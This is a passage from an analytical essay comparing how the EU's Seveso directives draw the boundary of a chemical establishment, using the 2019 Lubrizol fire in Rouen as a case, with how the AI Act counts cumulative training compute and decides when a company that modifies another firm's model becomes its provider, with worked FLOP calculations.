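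*Council Directive 88/610/EEC of 24 November 1988* widened the rules on storage. It kept the 500-metre test for stores belonging to the same manufacturer, so a company could not avoid the rules by dividing one stock among several nearby sheds. Operators had to count the maximum quantity in storage at any one time and add up different substances in the same hazard category, still in tonnes.

In its 1994 proposal, the European Commission objected that the list of installations named some undertakings and excluded others with identical hazards. It argued that this approach was inflexible and technically unsound, and left possible sources of major accidents unregulated. It wanted the law to apply wherever dangerous substances were present in large enough quantities. It also reported that most of the major accidents notified in the Community resulted from managerial or organisational failings.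 The Commission used that finding to justify requiring management systems, but it also supports regulating a unit that one management controls.

The Council of the European Union adopted the establishment as the unit in Seveso II and defined it almost exactly as it is defined today. Member states had to comply by February 1999, according to *Major-accident hazards (COMAH)* (Farmer, 2012).

The Commission explained in its recitals why it abandoned the list, but not why it abandoned the 500-metre distance test. Dropping that test widened the sum in some cases and can narrow it in others. Two storage facilities 800 metres apart on one large site now always belong to the same sum, whereas under the 1982 law the manufacturer could keep them separate if an accident at one could not affect the other. The 1982 law automatically grouped two plants of one manufacturer on separate plots 300 metres apart.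 Under the newer definition, they go into one sum only if they are part of the same "whole location", and the definition gives no distance for deciding that.

The older test more closely reflected whether two stocks could be involved in one physical accident. The newer unit is easier to match with a management system, an emergency plan and a responsible company. But even the 1982 law grouped only installations belonging to the same manufacturer, so a competitor's tank 50 metres away was already outside the total.

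### Neighbouring sites

An explosion at one site can damage tanks at the next and cause a second accident, which is called a domino effect. Article 9 of Seveso III requires the national authority to identify lower-tier and upper-tier establishments whose position, proximity and stocks may increase the risk or consequences of a major accident. Their operators must exchange suitable information so that each can take account of the overall hazard in its prevention policy and, where it has them, its safety report and emergency plan. They must also cooperate in informing the public and nearby sites that the law does not cover.

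The 1994 proposal would have gone further by requiring authorities to add up the stocks of neighbouring establishments and identify any group whose total reached the upper-tier quantity. If they found that proximity made a major accident in the group more likely or more serious, every establishment in it would have had to write a safety report. Two adjoining companies with 15 tonnes of chlorine each would have had a joint total of 30 tonnes, above today's upper-tier quantity of 25 tonnes. Under Seveso III, both stay lower-tier, and Article 9 can only require them to exchange information and cooperate.

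Adding neighbours' stocks would have measured the local danger better, but it would also have made a company's duties depend on decisions that it could neither control nor always foresee. A firm with 12 tonnes of chlorine could have had to write a safety report because the firm next door increased its stock from 12 tonnes to 14. Article 9 avoids this, and it may be enough where the main problem is that neither operator knows what the other has.

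Its weakness is that it applies only to sites already in scope. Two neighbouring sites with 9 tonnes of chlorine each hold 18 tonnes together, but neither is an establishment under the law, so the authority has no pair to identify. If only one site is in scope, its operator must include details of the other in its notification "where available". The Directive does not require the other site's operator to provide them.

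### The fire in Rouen

A fire broke out in the port area of Rouen in northern France at around 2:40 a.m. on 26 September 2019, according to Santé publique France's *The industrial fire in Rouen*. It started in an area that included the outdoor storage of Lubrizol, which makes lubricant additives, and the corner of two buildings at Normandie Logistique, the warehouse company next door. It spread over more than three hectares within two hours. The Ministère de l'Agriculture's *Retour d'expérience après l'incendie d'un site industriel à Rouen en septembre 2019* records that the fire was out in about twelve hours and caused no casualties.

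Lavérie's *Lubrizol*, a state inspector's account of the aftermath, describes Lubrizol's plant as an upper-tier Seveso establishment and its neighbour, which was not a Seveso site, as a warehouse under France's wider rules for classified installations.

Loubet (2019) reported in *À Rouen, les services de l'État relèvent des infractions sur le site* that 9,505 tonnes of products burned in total. The authorities' published list gave 5,253 tonnes for Lubrizol, according to France Bleu's *Incendie à l'usine Lubrizol à Rouen* (2019). That leaves 4,252 tonnes, about 45 per cent of the total, at Normandie Logistique, outside the boundary of the Seveso site.

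Some of the goods in the warehouse came from Lubrizol. At a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, a deputy asked Normandie Logistique how long it had stored products for Lubrizol, and whether they came only from the Rouen plant or also from the one at Oudalle, near Le Havre. The answer makes no difference to the totals under the Seveso definition, because a drum stopped counting towards Lubrizol's stock once it entered a site that Normandie Logistique controlled, even though it was still close enough to burn in the same fire.

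The boundary did not affect Lubrizol's tier, since its plant was already upper-tier. It had more effect on what the authorities knew about the warehouse. Seveso required Lubrizol to notify them of the quantity and physical form of its dangerous substances, but did not require this of Normandie Logistique. The deputy said the company had taken ten days to provide a list of the products stored and burned, and asked whether it should have been under stricter obligations.

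Article 9 alone would not have closed this gap, because it does not require the authority to identify pairs made up of a Seveso plant and a warehouse that Seveso does not cover. DREAL Normandie (2020), the regional environmental authority, still listed domino effects within and between sites among the first lessons of the fire.

It would be too simple to blame the boundary alone. DREAL Normandie divided the burned Lubrizol products by flash point, the temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapour to ignite:

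| Products that burned | Flash point | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Lubrizol, flammable | below 60°C | 13 |
| Lubrizol, combustible | 60 to 93°C | 849 |
| Lubrizol, classed as non-combustible | above 93°C | 4,399 |
| Normandie Logistique, classed as non-combustible | not given | about 4,200 |

The Lubrizol rows add up to 5,261 tonnes, slightly more than in the published list. Seveso's categories for flammable liquids stop at a flash point of 60°C, so only the first row would count in them. If those 13 tonnes were in ordinary storage, their lower-tier fraction would be 13/5,000, or 0.0026. Adding the warehouse's products would not raise that fraction, because DREAL Normandie put all of them in the non-combustible class. Some products may have counted for other reasons, such as harm to aquatic life, but the sum for physical hazards would have given almost no indication that a fire this large was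 possible. DREAL Normandie warned that, in a fire, products in this class behave more like flammable liquids.

Loubet reported that inspectors also found several infringements inside the site boundary at Lubrizol after the fire. A Senate inquiry, covered in BFMTV's *Incendie de l'usine Lubrizol* (2020), praised the technical handling of the emergency and considered the legal framework for managing industrial crises broadly satisfactory, but criticised how the authorities communicated with the public.

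Lavérie wrote that inspectors had begun new checks in response to the early findings. In September 2020 the French government tightened its national rules for warehouses and for stores of flammable and combustible liquids. It also required operators of many sites, including some not covered by Seveso, to keep an up-to-date list of the materials they store and make it available to the authorities. These rules address the missing information and the misleading fire classes more directly than a larger Seveso total would have. They do not change the EU definition, so a manufacturer that stores its products with the company next door still leaves them out of its own total.

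## Which computation counts towards a model's total in the EU

An inspector can check a Seveso total by visiting the site, because the substances are still there. Training compute leaves nothing similar to inspect, so a developer has to work out the total from records and estimates. The developer also needs to know which computation counts towards the model's total.

Article 51(2) of the AI Act, which sets the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, refers only to the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training". Recital 111 gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission says that providers should count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, and in particular any that directly contributes to updating its parameters.

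The rule is slightly wider than the recital, which covers activities "intended" to enhance capabilities. For example, fine-tuning a model to refuse requests for help with weapons counts because it changes the parameters, even though it isn't meant to make the model more capable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, also advises against exempting safety training, arguing that it is hard to separate from other training and can itself improve capabilities.

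### Two definitions of training compute

The European Commission uses "training compute" in two senses. For models with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model belongs in that category, it means the cumulative total under the general rule. For all other general-purpose AI models, it means only the computation that directly contributes to parameter updates. A developer therefore compares the computation for parameter updates with 10^23 FLOP and the cumulative total with 10^25 FLOP.

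The difference can matter for small models. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^22 FLOP to generate synthetic text and 9 × 10^22 to train a model on it. The cumulative total is 1.3 × 10^23, but only the 9 × 10^22 counts towards the lower threshold, so the model does not meet the indicative criterion. The Commission gives no reason for using two definitions. It does say it wants conditions that are simple to check, and a developer can calculate the narrower figure without knowing how the data was produced.

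It is less clear whether a model's attempts during reinforcement learning contribute "directly". Generating an attempt changes no parameters, but the update could not happen without it. Erben and colleagues would count computation if it updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Attempts meet the second condition because they reflect what the model can do at that moment and are of little use for training a different model.

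Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and 10^11 FLOP to train on it, so leaving out the computation used to generate attempts would have removed more than 99 per cent of the total. AlphaGo Zero was not a general-purpose model, but developers now train language models with reinforcement learning too. Under the cumulative definition, attempts count on either reading because they contribute to the model's capabilities.

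### Estimating the number of operations

The European Commission describes two ways to estimate training compute. The first uses the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that speed they achieved. The second uses the design of the model and is the rule of thumb introduced earlier:

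C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Of the six operations per parameter for each token, two belong to the forward pass, in which the model processes the text, and four to the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. Generating text requires only forward passes, so it takes about two. D counts repeated data each time the model trains on it. One model in the Commission's examples was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion.

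The two methods can give close results. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines*, a working document from April 2025, includes a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens. The design formula gives 1.98 × 10^22 FLOP, and the hardware formula gives 2.1 × 10^22, from 35,000 chip-hours at 56 per cent of a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

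Across 23 models, however, Erben and colleagues found that the two kinds of estimate differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A model near the threshold could be estimated at 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP by one method and 1.19 × 10^25 by the other. The researchers recommend that providers report both estimates and that regulators use their geometric mean.

The European Commission instead lets providers choose any method, provided that they document their assumptions and that, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported estimate. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP can meet this standard even if the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25. The AI Office had proposed to presume an approximation valid if it changed the result by less than 5 per cent. The Commission justifies the wider margin on the grounds that precise estimates are difficult to make, especially before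 training is complete.

The design formula leaves out the extra computation needed to relate distant parts of a long text to each other. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compared the formula's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a more detailed figure of 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6 per cent. They recommend a more detailed formula if developers start training mainly on sequences of more than 100,000 tokens.

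The formula also assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. The AI Office defined P as the number of parameters active in each forward pass, whereas the final guidelines define it as the total number and restrict the formula to dense models. For a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, using the total would overstate compute fifteenfold.

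All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. Chips can calculate with 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's speed. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained in 32-bit precision performs only slightly better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. Equal counting is therefore reasonable for these formats, and it prevents a developer from halving its total by switching to shorter numbers. A developer that applies the hardware formula must use the chip's peak speed for the format in which it trained the model.

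### What counts besides the training runs

When a company trains a model on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, it should count the forward passes that generated the data, including any data it discarded. In the European Commission's example, a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The computation for all 100 counts, because the company needed them to obtain the 10.

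The rule is harder to apply to data that a company buys. The buyer may not know whether the seller kept one sample in ten or one in a hundred, and the computation behind each kept sample is ten times greater in the second case. The AI Office recognised this problem and would have allowed reasonable estimates where precise information was impractical to obtain. The final annex has no separate rule for bought data, so the buyer has to stay within the general 30 per cent margin even though its estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten.

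Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that other models could reuse. They compare such data to a human-written dataset, which a company can store, sell and use again. They also object to treating a company that makes its own data differently from one that buys it. The Commission's rule avoids that in principle, because it depends on whether the data is public, not on who generated it. As they acknowledge, recital 111 lists synthetic data generation as something to count, which is the main difficulty with their proposal.

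A provider must also count the computation behind any existing weights that it merges into the model or uses as a starting point. The Commission gives no reason, but without this rule a developer could reset the count by copying its weights into a new model. If a company trains a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, uses its weights to start a larger model, and trains that model with another 7 × 10^24 FLOP, the larger model's total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Merging models that share an ancestor also raises a problem of double counting, which a later section discusses.

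### What the Commission leaves out

The annex lists six kinds of computation that providers need not include. The European Commission gives reasons for only half of the entries.

| Computation left out | Stated reason |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red teaming (adversarial testing) | It does not enhance capabilities |
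| Exploratory research, and failed experiments in generating synthetic data | It enhances capabilities only through lessons that humans learn |
| Training the parent model in distillation | None |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score attempts in reinforcement learning | None |
| Recomputing activations (intermediate results) to save memory | None |

The reason for leaving out public synthetic data applies to a developer that collects text from the internet and can't tell which pages a model wrote, but not to one that generated the data itself and knows how much compute that took. The exclusion has no exception for this second case, so a company could apparently reduce its total by publishing its synthetic data before training on it. Competitors could then use the data too, which may deter most companies. The annex doesn't specify when the data must become public.

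Evaluations can be left out of the total only if they are "purely" diagnostic. Red teaming no longer qualifies if the company turns the failures it finds into training examples, because it has then contributed to the model. The case is harder when a company saves 20 versions of a model during training, tests them all and releases the best. The tests improve the product by selection, much as choosing 10 samples out of 100 does, but no test result enters the training data. The wording probably allows the company to leave the tests out, although the reasoning about discarded samples supports counting the tests.

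Exploratory research contributes to capabilities, since developers use small experiments to find better ways of training large models. But one experiment may inform many later models, and it would be difficult to decide how much of its computation to count towards each. Erben and colleagues also leave out discarded experiments, which they regard as contributing to the field in general. The Commission's wording excludes computation that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". But if an AI agent ran the experiments and chose the training settings from the results, no human would have learnt the lesson, and on a literal reading the computation would count.

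The exclusion for distillation can remove the most computation from a model's total. Suppose a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to train a student on the outputs of a parent that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The student's total is 10^24 FLOP, plus the forward passes that generated the outputs if those outputs are not public. Counting the parent's training as well would put every student of that parent above 10^25 FLOP, however small or weak. Erben and colleagues add that nobody can reliably estimate how much a parent's computation improves the data it produces. They mention UltraFeedback, a dataset created using 17 models, many with undisclosed compute. These are good reasons not to count the parent's computation in full, but they don't show that its contribution is zero.

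For reward models, the Commission excludes only the training compute. Running a reward model to score millions of attempts contributes to the main model's capabilities, so the general rule appears to include it. Erben and colleagues make the same distinction for auxiliary models whose parameters stay fixed.

The exclusions for parents and auxiliary models apply "whether or not" these are the same model as the one under assessment. Read literally, this would let a company whose model learns from its own outputs leave out that model's entire training, since the model is its own parent. The Commission is unlikely to mean this, because computation that directly updates the parameters always counts. More plausibly, the wording means that a model's training is not counted a second time when the model also acts as its own parent or judge.

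Recomputing activations repeats work that the chips have already done, so it makes sense to leave it out of the total. If a developer repeats the whole forward pass, the number of operations per parameter and token rises by a third, from six to eight. The design formula excludes this repetition automatically. The hardware formula may include it, depending on whether U measures how busy the chips were or how much useful work they did.

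Developers have also tried to agree on what to count. The *Issue Brief* of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, calls for clear and consistent standards for measuring training compute. The forum sees compute as a temporary proxy and as one of several possible triggers for testing a model's capabilities directly. Erben and colleagues based their measurement guidance on the forum's but found that they had to add to it to cover the word "cumulative" in the AI Act. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, supports using compute for now because providers already have to track it to work out energy consumption. It also asks for an alternative based on capabilities.

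### How much computation comes after pre-training

These choices mattered less when pre-training made up almost all of the total. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training's share was 90 to 99 per cent when the EU drafted the AI Act. Erben and colleagues estimated that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, around 1 per cent of the 3.8 × 10^25 that Meta used for pre-training. Leaving out the fine-tuning would not have changed the model's status.

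The share of compute used after pre-training can now be much larger. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, used about 20 per cent of its compute after pre-training, a shift they say they would probably not have anticipated a year earlier. If a developer uses 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, the model's total is about 8.6 × 10^24 when the later stages make up 1 per cent of it. At 20 per cent, the total rises to 1.06 × 10^25 and exceeds the threshold.

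It is hard to say how typical 20 per cent is, because DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had published detailed information about its training methods and compute when Erben and colleagues wrote. Epoch AI lists distillation, synthetic data, reward models and reasoning training as methods that can use significant compute but often go uncounted. The EU's rule counts more of this compute than a sum of pre-training and fine-tuning would, but it omits the compute used to train reward models and the parent models used for distillation.

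A training stage's share of compute is also a poor guide to its effect, and even a complete count would hardly reflect the improvements in the following two examples. Erben and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model for which further training, using about 2 per cent of the original compute, raised the score on a set of school mathematics problems from 45 to 68 per cent. For Tülu 405B, an open model, training on pairs of better and worse answers raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2 and took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one part in 80,000 of the total.

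### Later work by the same provider

A provider's later work on a model belongs to the same lifecycle and adds to the same total. The European Commission also counts work that another company does on the provider's behalf. Suppose a model's total is 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP at release, and the provider then updates it three times, using 5 × 10^23 FLOP each time. The total is 9.8 × 10^24 after the second update and 1.03 × 10^25 after the third, so a model that has been on sale for a year or more can move into the stricter class.

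This interpretation is slightly at odds with recital 111, which refers to activities "prior to deployment". The Commission could answer that each update takes place before the company deploys the updated version. If training after the first release didn't count, a company could release a model early, just below the threshold, and finish training it afterwards.

The AI Office had proposed to treat a modified model as distinct from the provider's original if the modification used more than a third of the relevant compute threshold. For models with systemic risk, a third is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. This would have affected the documentation more than the compute total, because the AI Office also wanted to count the computation behind reused weights. Under the final rule, which is simpler, a provider keeps one set of documentation up to date throughout the model's lifecycle.

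A pre-training run that starts from random weights begins a new model, and the count returns to zero. A company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train one model and 9 × 10^24 to train a new successor from scratch has two models below the 10^25 threshold. If it had used the 9 × 10^24 to continue training the first model instead, that model's total would be 1.4 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

The rule is less clear when a provider develops one model in two directions. Suppose it uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, then trains one version for programmers and another for doctors, using a further 6 × 10^23 FLOP on each. Each version then has 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP of training. But if both belong to one model's lifecycle and all of its development counts, the total is 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting them separately fits the general rule better, since the medical training contributes nothing to the programming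 version. The Commission does not address this case.

The total can also include computation done before the model's lifecycle begins. For example, a company may generate synthetic data months before pre-training, and that computation counts.

### A worked ledger

Suppose a company develops a dense model with 200 billion parameters. It uses its own older 400-billion-parameter model to write synthetic examples for fine-tuning. The first batch is useless, so the company discards all of it. It then changes the instructions, generates a second batch and keeps one-twentieth of that. In reinforcement learning, a simple program checks the answers, so there is no reward model. None of the data is public.

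| Work | Calculation | FLOP (× 10^24) | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 6.5 trillion tokens | 6 × 2×10^11 × 6.5×10^12 | 7.80 | Yes |
| Second synthetic batch, 1 trillion tokens | 2 × 4×10^11 × 10^12 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on the 50 billion tokens kept | 6 × 2×10^11 × 5×10^10 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning: generating 1 trillion tokens of attempts | 2 × 2×10^11 × 10^12 | 0.40 | Yes |
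| Reinforcement learning: training on half of those tokens | 6 × 2×10^11 × 5×10^11 | 0.60 | Yes |
| First synthetic batch, 750 billion tokens | 2 × 4×10^11 × 7.5×10^11 | 0.60 | Unclear |
| Small exploratory training runs | From hardware records | 1.20 | No |
| Training the older model on 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 4×10^11 × 10^13 | 24.00 | No |

Including the first synthetic batch raises the total from 9.66 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, to 1.026 × 10^25 FLOP, which triggers the Act's presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities.

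The annex can be read either way on whether the first batch counts. Providers should count discarded synthetic data, but they may leave out experiments in synthetic data generation "that fail and whose results are discarded". The better reading is probably that the company may leave the batch out. The European Commission counts rejected samples because they were necessary to create the selected ones, but the company selected nothing from the first batch, so none of it reached the model.

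However, it makes the result depend on details that have little to do with the model's capabilities. If the company had kept a few hundred good examples from the first batch, the reason for counting rejected samples would apply and the whole 6 × 10^23 FLOP would probably count. The same would be true if it had treated both batches as one run and changed the instructions halfway through. The older model would have used the same amount of compute in each case.

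Other rules would change the total by more. If only the samples that the company kept in the second batch counted, the total would fall to 8.90 × 10^24, or to 8.86 × 10^24 if the company published those samples before training. The approach of Erben and colleagues also gives 8.86 × 10^24, because they would exclude both batches as reusable data but count the attempts in reinforcement learning. They would also let providers omit minor techniques that together take less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. The company could then omit all the work after pre-training, which would reduce the total to 7.80 × 10^24.

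They chose 20 per cent because it is about the size of the error that remains after averaging the two estimation methods. That is a reason not to insist on exact records for small items, but it does not justify counting those items as zero, because omissions always lower the total, while measurement errors can raise or lower it.

Uncertainty in the largest entry can matter more than the dispute over the first batch. Suppose the company checks its pre-training figure with the hardware formula, using 8,000 chips that ran for 28 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, the formula gives 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 7.8 × 10^24 in the ledger. At 45 per cent, it gives 8.7 × 10^24, which would bring the model's total to about 1.06 × 10^25 even without the first batch.

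The 30 per cent margin around the company's estimate of 9.66 × 10^24 runs from about 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25. The European Commission doesn't say what a provider should do when the margin includes the threshold of 10^25. But a provider may have to notify early if it can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to reach the threshold, so the company might have to notify during training even if it is right about the first batch. If it decides that it doesn't have to, the Commission will see how it treated that batch only if it asks for the company's records.

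## When modifying another company's model makes the modifier a provider

A company that buys a chemical site counts all the hazardous substances already there in its Seveso sum. By contrast, when a company further trains another firm's AI model, the European Commission compares the compute used for the new training with that used for the original training. The company becomes a provider only if its own contribution is large enough.

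The AI Act doesn't say who is responsible after a modification, or what kind of modification creates a new model, as the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. One recital says only that models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". Section 3.2 of the guidelines is meant to answer these questions.

### A significant change in the model

Under the European Commission's Blue Guide, a general handbook on EU product law, important changes meant to alter a product's original performance, purpose or type may make it a new product. By analogy, the Commission treats a downstream modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality (the range of tasks it can do), capabilities or systemic risk.

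Most companies that build on a model will not come close to this. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide to these roles, describes a company that builds a model into a customer-facing chatbot and sells the chatbot under its own brand. That company is the provider of an AI system (the finished product), which the Act covers under separate rules. If the company has done only modest fine-tuning, the original developer remains the provider of the model.

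Who counts as the modifier can be unclear when a customer fine-tunes a model through an online service, because the customer supplies the examples while the model's owner runs the training and keeps the weights. The European Commission decides such cases individually and says that control over the weights may be an important factor. On that basis, the owner would often count as the modifier, and the extra training would be part of the owner's later work on the model.

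A company can place a model on the market without selling it. One of the Commission's examples is using a model in internal processes that are essential for providing a service to others or that affect people's rights. A bank that heavily modified a model and used it only to assess loan applications could therefore become a provider, even if no customer had access to the model.

### The one-third criterion

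The European Commission uses the one-third criterion instead of checking directly for a significant change by testing the model before and after the modification. A modifier meets the criterion if its modification compute is more than a third of the original model's training compute, or equivalently, more than a quarter of the two amounts combined.

The criterion is indicative, and the guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment. A modifier above the one-third threshold could argue that the model has hardly changed, and the Commission could in principle treat a modifier below it as a provider because the change was significant. The guidelines describe both kinds of exception for the 10^23 criterion, but not explicitly for modifiers.

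The European Commission's *General FAQ* is firmer than the guidelines. It says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than one-third of the original compute. A company that read only the FAQ might conclude that it would not become a provider below one-third, whatever its training did to the model, but the guidelines do not guarantee this.

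In April 2026, the FAQ still gave the one-third figure, and the European Commission's policy summary page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, still said that only significant modifications bring duties. The AI Office has since published a longer set of answers. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, these say that responsibility can depend on the level of modification and on operational control over the resulting system. This seems compatible with the guidelines, which also consider control, and CADE reports no new figure. Mayer Brown's review of July 2026 mentions no change to the criterion, but it doesn't discuss modifiers.

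The official text is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), available in all 24 EU languages. Citing it by section is safer than citing it by paragraph, because the version the Commission approved on 18 July 2025 refers to the criterion as paragraph 60, although it appears in paragraph 63.

### What the criterion means in training data

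For a dense model, the design formula C ≈ 6 · P · D turns the criterion into a comparison of tokens. If the modifier trains all the weights and leaves the number of parameters P unchanged, the ratio of modification compute to original compute is

(6 · P · D_new) / (6 · P · D_old) = D_new / D_old

where D_old is the number of tokens in the original training and D_new the number in the modification. The modifier meets the criterion if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original provider did.

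For example, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. One-third of that is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to train it on 5 trillion tokens. A modifier that fine-tunes the model on 50 billion tokens, as in the previous section's ledger, uses 1 per cent of that third.

If the same model had been trained on only 2 trillion tokens, the modifier would need just over 0.67 trillion. But training the original would then have taken 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, slightly less than the indicative figure for a general-purpose AI model, so the modifier would have to consider the criterion only if the model was general-purpose anyway.

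Repeated data also counts each time it is used in the modification. If the original is the model trained 164 times on 61 billion tokens, a modifier with a different dataset of the same size would meet the criterion after 55 passes through it. The possibility of reusing a modest amount of data many times weakens one of the European Commission's reasons for the criterion, which is that a modification this large can be expected to have used a significant amount of data.

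The number of tokens needed to reach the one-third threshold changes if the modifier alters the size of the model or trains only part of it. If it expands the 8-billion-parameter model to 16 billion parameters, each token takes twice as much computation, so 2.5 trillion tokens are enough. Many developers instead freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones. They can then skip calculating adjustments for the frozen weights in the backward pass, which reduces the work from about six operations per parameter and token to about four. The 8-billion-parameter model would then need about 7.5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

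The ratio also depends on which definition of training compute applies. Suppose a company modifies an ordinary model that took 10^24 FLOP to train. The company uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP to generate private synthetic data and another 2 × 10^23 to train the model on it. For an ordinary model, only the second amount counts, so the ratio is 20 per cent and the company does not become a provider. If the cumulative definition applied, as it does for models with systemic risk, the ratio would be 40 per cent.

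### Three documented cases

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, built Tülu 405B on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. One-third of Meta's pre-training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 25,000 times what the institute used for the training on pairs of answers described earlier. The institute also trained the model in other ways, but even if all its training used a thousand times as much compute as that step, the total would be only 4 per cent of the amount needed to meet the criterion.

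In the other two cases, developers did the later training on their own models, so the cases show only what would have happened if a separate company had done it.

| Later training | Compared with the original compute | Above one-third? |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 405B, training on pairs of answers | 0.001% | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B | 0.9% | No |
| All training of DeepSeek-R1 after pre-training | 25% | No |

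The DeepSeek figure comes from the estimate that about 20 per cent of the total compute was used after pre-training. Dividing that 20 per cent by the 80 per cent used for pre-training gives a ratio of 25 per cent. A separate company that did this later training would therefore not have become the model's provider, even though the training produced a leading reasoning model. It would have become the provider if it had used slightly over a third more compute than that.

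The European Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking". It expects the number to rise as companies use more compute to modify models. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a guide from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the threshold as relatively high. If developers keep moving compute from pre-training to later stages, as DeepSeek did, more modifications could meet the criterion without any change in the rule. How soon that happens also depends on whether a model's attempts during reinforcement learning count as contributing "directly" to parameter updates, which is unclear for ordinary models, as discussed in the previous section.

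### The Commission's case for a ratio

The European Commission prefers a ratio to a fixed amount because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. At six operations per parameter and token, 3 × 10^21 FLOP is enough to train a model with one billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, but a model with 70 billion parameters on only about 7 billion tokens. With a fixed limit of that size, a company could retrain the small model extensively and have no duties, while routine fine-tuning of the large one might make the company a provider.

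A ratio removes this difference. A small model has a lower limit, but modifying it also takes less compute, and the Commission concludes that its rule treats models equally regardless of their number of parameters.

That is correct about parameters, but the argument supports a different rule from the one the Commission adopted. Dividing the modification compute by the number of parameters would be enough to correct for size, and would in effect set the same limit on new tokens for every model. The Commission divides by the original training compute, so the limit also depends on how much data the original provider used.

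Two models in the Commission's annex show the effect. One has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and the other has 2.5 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion. If a company trains each of them on another 5 trillion tokens, it becomes the provider of the larger model, because 5 trillion is 42 per cent of 12 trillion, but not of the smaller one, because 5 trillion is 14 per cent of 36 trillion.

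There may be a good reason for this. A model that has already learned from more data might need more new data before it changes significantly, so a fixed number of tokens could be the wrong measure. The Commission argues only from size and does not make this claim about how models behave. A later section examines the claim.

A ratio also allows very large modifications of the largest models. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a modifier can use up to 10^25 without meeting the criterion. The AI Act presumes that a model trained from scratch with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced.

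The Commission gives companies that make large modifications to such models their own duties on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how the modification will change the systemic risk. This suggests that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications. That is plausible for a fine-tuning run of 10^22 FLOP, but much less so for one of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which another company may carry out years later on data the original provider has never seen.

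### When the original compute is unknown

If a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the European Commission replaces the one-third criterion with a fixed amount of compute. That amount is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose AI model.

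| Original training compute (FLOP) | Limit if known | Limit if unknown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^23 | 6.7 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 2 times |
| 5 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 50 times |
| 9 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 90 times |
| 3 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3 times |

If the model in the second row has 70 billion parameters, a modifier that knows the original compute can train it on almost 4 trillion tokens before meeting the criterion. A modifier that doesn't know that figure can train it on only about 80 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the original training data.

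The fixed amounts are conservative, because a modifier that stays below them is also below the true limit. A model that is general-purpose under the indicative criterion took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, so a third of its training compute is more than the fixed amount of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The same is true of models classed as having systemic risk because their training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

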